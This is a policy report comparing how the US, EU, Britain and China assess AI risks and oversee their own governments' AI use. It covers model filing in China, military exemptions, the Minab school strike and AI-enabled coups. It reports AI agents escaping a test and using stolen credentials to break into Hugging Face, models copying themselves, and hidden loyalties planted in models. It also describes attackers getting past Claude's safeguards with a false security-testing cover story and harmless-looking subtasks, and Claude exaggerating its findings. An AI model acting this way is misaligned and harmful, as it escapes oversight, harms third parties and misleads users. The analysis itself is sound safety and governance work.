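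None of the code's four named risks covers a supplier that withdraws a model on its government's orders. Samwald and colleagues do list economic security as an example of a wider risk, but few companies are likely to report their own government as a danger to their customers.

### Company reports and state direction

Rules that ignore nationality can still give the AI Office an uneven view of the risks, because it gets most of its information from developers. A signatory sends the office a report with test results and a justification for releasing the model. Outside evaluators with no financial ties to the company normally have to test the model too, but the company can go without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified.

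The reports must include at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples would usually miss a model that misbehaves in one run out of 100. The AI Office can ask for more, but it needs a reason to suspect something and enough staff to read the extra samples.

The EU also depends on companies to report incidents. The code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cyberattack by its model and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

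Secret direction by a state is even harder to detect. The code calls for companies to describe how governments influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model. That description would include OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. But the code also allows companies to redact whatever national security laws require. An American company might have to withhold its results on the classified cyber benchmark. A Chinese company, if one signed the code, could presumably also withhold secret orders to change a model.

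The EU has assessed state influence over suppliers before. In 2020 its governments agreed on measures for 5G networks that include assessing whether a foreign government could pressure an equipment maker. In 2023 the Commission concluded that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. A similar assessment for AI would cover the laws a developer is subject to and who controls it, as well as what its model can do. If applied consistently, it would also have to cover American companies that the US government can order to cut off European customers.

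General rules can apply to a Chinese company without such an assessment. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, under a law that applies equally to American companies. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the AI Office sent its first safety requests to leading developers around the world. Until the Commission publishes the list, outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek and Zhipu had to answer the same questions as OpenAI.

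## China's AI safety documents and security warnings

DeepSeek and Zhipu must go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC's rules deal mainly with companies in China and the content their models produce. Most official warnings about foreigners appear in a white paper on national security, public notices from the Ministry of State Security, and the government's responses to American chip controls. Reading only the CAC's rules or only the ministry's notices would therefore give an incomplete picture of China's concerns, which include both its own companies and foreign spies.

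### How a chatbot gets approved

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or discriminates by sex or ethnicity. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, the provider has to assess its security and file it with the CAC. The usual procedure is:

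1. The company tests the service, or pays an outside firm to do so, using a standard from the committee TC260.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules it gave to the people who labeled its training data.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. The national CAC decides whether to accept the service and, if it does, adds it to a public list with a filing number.
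5. The company launches the service. If it later finds illegal output, it has to stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

Companies wait for a filing number before they launch, although a filing formally only informs the regulator. This makes the process licensing in much the same sense as the American arrangement for GPT-5.6, except that China has published more of its criteria. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. The Financial Times reported that year that one company failed at first, and that its staff did not know why and asked peers at other companies what to change.

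Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms check the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. These rules should help police trace a deepfake to someone who made it with a Chinese service, but they will be of little help if it was made with a foreign tool that adds no metadata.

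### How much of the test is political

TC260 published its testing standard in February 2024, and a national version took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five classes and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Class of risk | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
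| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialized services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The company's full set must have at least 2,000 questions, and the company can choose how to distribute the other 870. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions. Some of the ordinary questions are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

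Three of the test's 31 risks (10%) are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the country's image, and encouraging separatism or social instability. Counting the whole class on socialist values raises the share to 26%, but that class also includes terrorism and pornography, which many other governments restrict. The class accounts for 35% of the minimum questions and 64% of the minimum keywords. The keyword share is larger because TC260 recommends at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the class, 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for the rest.

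*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary ones. The keyword quotas fit that judgment better than the list of risks does.

The test counts a subversive answer against a model whether a foreign agent planted it or the model learned it from a novel, so it doesn't depend on a foreign adversary. Like CAISI's capability tests, it would also be unlikely to trigger a hidden backdoor. In the 2024 standard, TC260 told providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

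The standard treats foreign models differently in one respect, by requiring a company that builds a public service on somebody else's model to use one that has already gone through filing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so the CAC has had little occasion to test them through filing. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it reaches Chinese users without following the rules.

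The 2023 measures leave a larger gap outside China. They protect the public in China, so they don't cover a company in Ohio that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own servers. The Chinese regulator could approve Zhipu's chatbot for use in China without measuring how well the downloadable version writes attack code.

### Official warnings about foreigners

The Chinese government's May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, accuses anti-China forces in the West of trying to contain China and of infiltration and sabotage. It also opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and using security to justify coercing other countries, a complaint that fits American export controls well.

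The government's own concept of security is broad. It covers AI, biosecurity and public health, according to The Diplomat (2025), and its "fundamental task" is political security, which means upholding the Communist Party's absolute leadership and the socialist system. A government can define security this broadly at home and still object to another country's export bans without outright hypocrisy. But this definition affects who can count as a source of threats. In the terms of securitization theory, the party's rule is part of what must be protected, so officials can hardly describe the party as a danger.

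The Ministry of State Security gives more practical warnings, usually on the social media app WeChat. In August 2025 it warned about poisoned training data, citing research in which only 0.01% false text in the data increased a model's harmful output by 11.2%. That warning would apply whether the false text came from a careless Chinese developer or a foreign spy.

Around the end of 2025, the ministry described a case with a clearer foreign connection. Staff at an organization had used an open-source AI tool to process internal files on a computer that was accessible from the internet and had no password. Someone using overseas internet addresses then downloaded sensitive material. The ministry also accused a hostile foreign group of making a deepfake video to mislead the Chinese public. It didn't name the organization or the group, so outsiders can't check either case. An overseas address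 is also weak evidence of who was responsible, because hackers routinely send their traffic through other countries. The ministry's advice, such as setting a password and keeping secret files out of AI tools, is sensible whoever the attacker is.

Chinese officials, like American ones, have raised concerns about backdoors in foreign technology. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The CAC had some reason to ask, since members of the U.S. Congress had proposed requiring location checks in exported chips, but it published no test showing that the H20 had either capability.

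Such warnings also help Chinese chipmakers, and they are hard to separate from the trade dispute. In November 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to end retaliation against American chip companies. The United States later allowed sales of a better chip, the H200. A year after the deal, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The low orders might reflect fear of backdoors or of another American ban, or ordinary industrial policy.

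Chinese commentators also criticize foreign-adversary framing in the United States. In September 2026 Huxiu published a translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Washington think tank CNAS. The Chinese editors wrote in a preface that the report's "security threats" ultimately served to lobby the American government to suppress China. They may be right about some of the report's uses, but that wouldn't make its measurements wrong. The editors included most of those measurements, such as DeepSeek R1's score of 38.6% on a test of practical virology, compared with an average of 22.6% for humans.

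### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. Experts from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding, but TC260 tends to turn such guidance into standards. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it.

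The framework has three classes of risk, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards):

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms and insecure data.
- Application risks come from how people use it, such as for deepfakes or help with weapons.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and high energy use.

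TC260 also proposes five risk grades, from low to extremely serious. A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The developer's nationality is not a factor, which makes the scheme closer to the EU's rules than to CAISI's task list.

Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 and find the biggest changes in its treatment of open-weight models, jobs and catastrophic risks. TC260 warns that a flaw in an open base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could train malicious versions. It proposes little beyond assessing such flaws more thoroughly. It also warns that terrorists and extremist groups could use AI to find knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it tells developers to keep sensitive material out of the training data.

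A new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI begins with loss of control. TC260 calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an extreme situation. China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. Circuit breakers address both worries, so readers can't tell from the text whether human control or party control matters more to the CAC.

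The framework rarely refers to foreign governments. The clearest reference is in the official English text of the first version, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces. TC260 complains there that certain countries use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain and could cut off chips, software and tools. The text also lists the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, without naming anyone responsible. In version 2.0, the main misusers Sheehan and Singer describe are criminals and terrorists.

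Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote both versions mainly for a domestic audience, even after considering its official English translations. The CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Later guidance has also been aimed at Chinese industry. In January 2026 the state research academy CAICT (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, offered companies a framework for putting safety into practice because, it argued, AI risks had become more varied and harder to test for than ordinary cybersecurity risks.

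### Who tests models in China

China's closest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main role has been to represent China in international discussions. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that a world AI organization China proposed in 2025 would take over that role.

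In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reported tests of frontier models from China and the United States in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication. In each area it set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

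Researchers at Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, had published a more alarming result in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models the tools to act as agents and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. The machine had been set up to allow copying, so the test is weak evidence that either model could spread across well-defended computers. But the researchers were willing to publish a worse result for a Chinese model than for an American one.

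The Chinese government does not appear to publish a series comparable to CAISI's reports on named foreign models. This may be because few people in China depend on American models and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access from China. A Chinese official who wanted to warn companies about American AI would find a report on chips more useful. The Ministry of State Security or the military could also be testing American models and keeping the results secret, as American agencies will with their classified cyber benchmark.

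### The Trump–Xi talks

In 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments began to discuss AI as a danger to both. President Trump visited Beijing in May, and by late September officials had held the first AI dialogue between the two countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi Jinping came to the White House that week and proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

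Neither government published a detailed agreement, so the evidence consists mostly of what each chose to announce.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

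The September texts match almost word for word, except for the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council continued to use "AI", as shown in the two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

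The difference in November is more important. Bessent called the understanding on military decisions one of the trip's major achievements. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has only a general sentence about AI safety and human control, and doesn't mention the military. Official summaries leave out a lot, so Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments announced it.

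The Americans still described China as an adversary while talking about shared danger. In the interview in which he praised the agreement, Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip restrictions again, including for overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Adversaries can cooperate on a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they kept a hotline while aiming missiles at each other.

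If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, an early warning from Washington through the new channel might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also allow the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. To send a warning, a government would also have to admit a failure to its main rival, and it might first have to learn of that failure from a company that preferred to keep quiet.

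Criminals and terrorists are probably an easier subject for China and the United States, because neither government has to accept blame for them. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, published six essays on their misuse of AI after discussions with the Brookings Institution and a mediation group in Munich. One is about whether the two countries can contain the risk together. They would have to deal with open-weight models, on which their interests differ. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reported that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. A Chinese promise to prevent misuse won't stop a criminal who already has a copy of a model. Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in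 by OpenAI's agents, it used a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyze some of the malicious code.

### Who examines the party and the state

China's rules give officials considerable power over domestic developers, but much less is publicly known about who oversees those officials. The CAC, which approves models and decides which political content they must avoid, is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it is badly placed to investigate whether the party has misused a model. The 2023 measures also exclude AI that an organization uses without offering it to the public, and this exemption covers much of what a government agency might do with AI.

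If an official secretly told a developer to make its chatbot report users who asked about a protest, a user who found out could complain to the CAC, but the CAC might have given the order. American oversight has many gaps, but Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, and a judge could publish the government's reasons and reject them. No AI developer is publicly known to have challenged the CAC in court over a filing.

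US and Chinese tests can also score the same answer in opposite ways. CAISI counts it as a sign of censorship if a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan, while a Chinese assessor would fail a model that contradicted it. Neither test would show whether an official had asked for something beyond the published rules.

Companies' keyword lists and test questions mostly stay confidential, and the CAC publishes a list of the services it accepts but not its assessments of them or the applications it rejects. Outsiders can't tell how often officials reject a model for political reasons, whether they look for backdoors in Chinese models, or what they do if they find one. Much of the public evidence about censorship in Chinese models comes from foreign researchers' tests of open-weight models, but these researchers can't test a model that runs only inside a ministry.

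## How governments treat risks from their own use of AI

Outsiders can't test a model that runs only inside a government agency, whether that agency is a Chinese ministry, the Pentagon or MI5. The United States, the EU, Britain and China all have rules for AI that affects the public, but those rules don't cover much of its military and intelligence use.

### Four sets of exemptions

American agencies follow a White House memo from April 2025, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For example, if the housing department wants a model to flag fraudulent applications for rent assistance, it must first test the model and write an impact assessment that covers,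 among other things, the quality of the data. Someone in the department who didn't help develop the model must review that assessment. Once the model is in use, the department has to monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. If the department can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the model or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer, and it normally has to publish a summary of any waiver.

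None of this applies to national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command, but not for routine business such as payroll. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules altogether. Neither they nor the Defense Department has to publish the yearly list of AI uses required of other agencies.

In October 2024, the Biden administration wrote separate rules for national security systems, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The rules prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their right to free speech. It is unclear how closely agencies still follow them.

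The EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. In *Recital 24*, legislators justified the exemption by citing the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states, and international law, which governs warfare. They did not cite foreign enemies. The Act would apply if a police force borrowed an army's facial recognition system for ordinary police work. An essay on Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that governments can't avoid EU privacy law simply by citing national security when they order phone companies to hand over data.

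British departments must publish a record of any algorithm that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers the Ministry of Defence but not bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, which in practice means MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The policy counts people of any nationality, anywhere in the world, as the public, so a British tool for choosing bombing targets seems to need a record. But the ministry could replace sensitive details with "EXEMPT: National security", or withhold the whole record if even the tool's existence were secret.

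China's 2023 measures on generative AI leave the widest gap because they exclude any model that isn't offered to the public. The exclusion applies whatever the model is used for, so it covers a tax office's internal model as well as a spy agency's. China's privacy law does apply to state bodies, but if one breaks it, the remedy is mainly an order from a superior body or a regulator.

| | Who or what is exempt | Who can still check | Are the results public? |
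|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National security systems; intelligence agencies' high-impact AI | Inspectors general, Congress, courts, military testers | Sometimes, often with parts removed |
| EU | AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes | National courts, parliaments and watchdogs; the European Court of Human Rights | Court judgments usually are; the rest varies by country |
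| United Kingdom | Intelligence agencies; sensitive details of other bodies' tools | A judge-led commissioner, a committee of Parliament, a special tribunal | Partly, in edited reports |
| China | Any generative AI not offered to the public | Superior state, party and military bodies | Rarely |

### How an exemption can hide a domestic threat

Suppose an American intelligence agency uses the housing department's model to look for possible foreign agents among airline passengers. The model may make the same kinds of mistakes, but the agency does not have to follow the memo's rules on testing, impact assessments and appeals. Although the exemption exists because of foreign agents, most of the people who miss a flight because of an error might be Americans. During Biden's presidency, Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* warned that such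 exemptions could obscure how AI helps decide who goes on a watchlist, whom officers search at an airport, and whom the military kills.

The missing records also affect later assessments. A researcher comparing harm from foreign hackers with harm from domestic agencies would find plenty of reports on the hackers and very few on the watchlist, and might conclude that domestic agencies cause little harm when nobody outside them had been able to check. Deliberate abuse would be even harder to notice. If an official added journalists to the watchlist, the official's own staff would be best placed to find out.

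Governments have good reasons for secrecy, though. If the Pentagon published when its software fails to recognize a missile launcher, Iran would know when to move its launchers. Oversight bodies can also scrutinize a system that is kept secret from the public. In 2023 a British tribunal that can hear secret evidence ruled that MI5 had unlawfully kept people's data for years. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published a critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal to discuss planned strikes.

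The American military also tests its AI, and some poor results have become public. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow.

The officials subject to these checks also have some power over them. President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half.

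### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports so that staff can plan a strike in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Software for choosing military targets is a clear example of a national security system.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That same day, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, according to an Associated Press (2026) reconstruction. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

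Public information was enough to identify the school. An Iranian business directory listed it, and satellite images showed that its part of a Revolutionary Guard compound had new walls and a separate entrance.

Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. In March, one said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Others said that Defense Intelligence Agency data still described the building as part of a military base. An analyst had questioned this as early as 2019, according to a July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relayed a Los Angeles Times report, blamed computer systems that didn't share the analyst's note. Three people told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence,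 according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These accounts are consistent, but some may come from the same few people.

The accounts of AI's role are inconsistent. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, and that software that compared old and new images might have caught the mistake. By September, however, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike.

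Reports also differ on the role of Claude, which was built into Maven. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarized documents, while The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

Maven may have made such errors more common without causing this one. We can't infer how long anyone spent on the school from the rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, because reviewers would normally have checked a fixed target a day or two before the strike. The total number of strikes is more worrying. If one target in 1,000 rests on an outdated record, a campaign against 1,300 targets would include about one such error. By O'Connor's figures, the United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets in the first month, which would mean about 13 such errors even if the software worked perfectly.

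*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab to American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Amodei also said the use had not crossed the company's red lines, according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a story republished from the Russian state outlet RT. Both companies have a reason to play down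 their part.

But Amodei's ignorance is plausible. In its court fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic showed that it can't access a model running on military systems. This lack of access protects the military from sabotage by a supplier, but it also prevents the supplier from checking what the military does with the model.

In April, the Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which ran the war. An official told Egypt Independent that the findings had been delayed since then because failures that went back years needed further investigation. Members of Congress called for publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26. The public therefore has no official account of whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike,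 or whether anyone had tested how the system handles old data.

It is hard to know whether the civilian rules would have saved the school. They would have required the Pentagon to assess the quality of Maven's data, where the failure seems to have been, but a general assessment could easily have missed one outdated record among thousands. The rules would have made more difference afterward, because the Pentagon would have had to watch for harmful effects and stop using any part of the system that didn't comply.

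Minab also shows how the other checks work in practice. Investigators quickly found that the United States was probably responsible. Legislators wrote letters, but most letters came from Democrats, who could not issue subpoenas because they controlled neither house of Congress. They will have that power from January 2027.

### AI and seizures of power

A targeting error is an accident. Some researchers worry more about officials or company leaders who would use AI to take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that coups have always needed many people. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets and civil servants to keep the government running, and enough of them may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the president would no longer need their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe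 three ways this could happen:

- A leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Somebody secretly trains AI systems to serve one person while they appear to follow the law. If developers use these systems to build later models, or the army adopts them, the hidden loyalty could spread.
- A few people at a company or in a government get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

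Company executives are best placed to use the second and third. A head of state could use any of them, perhaps with an executive's help. The danger arises mainly once AI surpasses human experts at this kind of work, so it doesn't follow that anyone could stage such a coup with Maven.

There are several reasons to doubt the argument. Exclusive access may not last, since Zhipu took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. Five months could still be long enough for a coup, but probably not for keeping control of the country afterward. Armies still depend on people, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove humans from decisions to kill. Some researchers would also put other dangers first, as Banerjee and Aarne do with foreign states. However, a good test for hidden loyalties should catch a model whether it serves Beijing or the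 chief executive of the company that built it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and outside audits to check for secret loyalties. But a military model that can refuse orders gives some power to whoever decides what it refuses. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the company having that power. Congress could instead write the limits into law, so that neither the company nor the defense secretary would set them alone.

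No major threat assessment from the four governments seems to discuss the danger from a government's own use of AI. The American, British and EU assessments concentrate on hostile states, terrorists, criminals and hackers, and China's white paper would be very unlikely to name the Communist Party as a threat.

Concentration of power comes up in the British institute's founding paper and the EU's code for AI developers, but neither is a threat assessment. Threat analysts may leave the subject out because nobody has yet used AI to seize a government, or because they report to the leaders they would have to describe as possible threats.

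## Who was behind recorded AI incidents

The public record of AI incidents can misrepresent which threat sources do the most damage, because an incident enters it only if somebody notices and publishes it, and the chances of both depend on who was responsible. Suppose foreign hackers misuse a company's models 100 times, and the company's own agents break out of their tests 100 times. If the company publishes 40 of the hacking cases and five of the breakouts, the record will contain eight hacking cases for every breakout.

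### Where the records come from

AI companies publish the most detailed accounts of misuse because they can see what customers ask their models to do, but they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes selected operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic cautions that these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse."

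A company also sees only how its own models are used. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, so each developer could have seen only part of the operation. No developer can see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Company reports therefore probably understate the misuse of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

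The company investigating an incident is sometimes also a target. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign from China against American data centers and OpenAI itself. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts, but called it significant because it targeted "a foundation of US technological leadership".

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Of the account holders, 69% had sought help developing attack tools. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of that rise. The study can't show how many of the accounts belonged to states and how many to criminals, because it anonymized the data and counted techniques.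 It also included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, which may have left out the most careful attackers.

Two public incident databases include scams, faulty products and other harms that companies' threat reports leave out. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects mostly news reports that people submit, and the OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically, so both miss incidents that journalists never hear about. The AI Incident Database is a poor basis for counting incidents by threat source because it lists who developed a system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, but not necessarily who caused the harm. The "deployer" might be a hospital that bought a bad product or an anonymous scammer.

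Government agencies can draw on intelligence and police work, which companies mostly can't, but they publish selectively too. For example, the three US agencies gave a detailed account of distillation by Chinese companies, while the Pentagon has withheld its findings on the Minab school strike.

### Five cases, all with American models

| Case | Actor, as first reported | Model | Method | Reported harm |
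|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | A cybercriminal | Claude | Stole files and threatened to publish them | At least 17 organizations affected; some demands above $500,000 |
| Espionage, published November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude | Largely automated break-ins | About 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions |
| Influence in Latin America, published October 2026 | Russian operatives | ChatGPT | A front research center and forged leaks | False claims that drew official denials |
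| Influence over the US-Iran conflict, published October 2026 | Operators apparently in Iran | ChatGPT | Seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles published or republished |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI's own agents | An OpenAI model under test | Escaped a test and used stolen credentials | Unauthorized access to another company's servers |

In the first four cases, an outsider chose the goal and an American company supplied the tool, so the categories "foreign" and "domestic" overlap. An intelligence analyst would classify the espionage as Chinese, while a regulator might ask why Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop it sooner.

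Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the extortion worked. The criminal gave Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and stole records, including medical and financial ones. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The criminal relied on the threat of publishing the records and did not lock the victims' computers.

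The Chinese group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) used much the same cover story, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a human took two to ten minutes to review and approve the work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

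A safeguard that detected false claims of security testing would have hindered both the criminal and the spies. For the developer, at least, the attacker's identity may matter less than how the attacker gets past the model's defenses.

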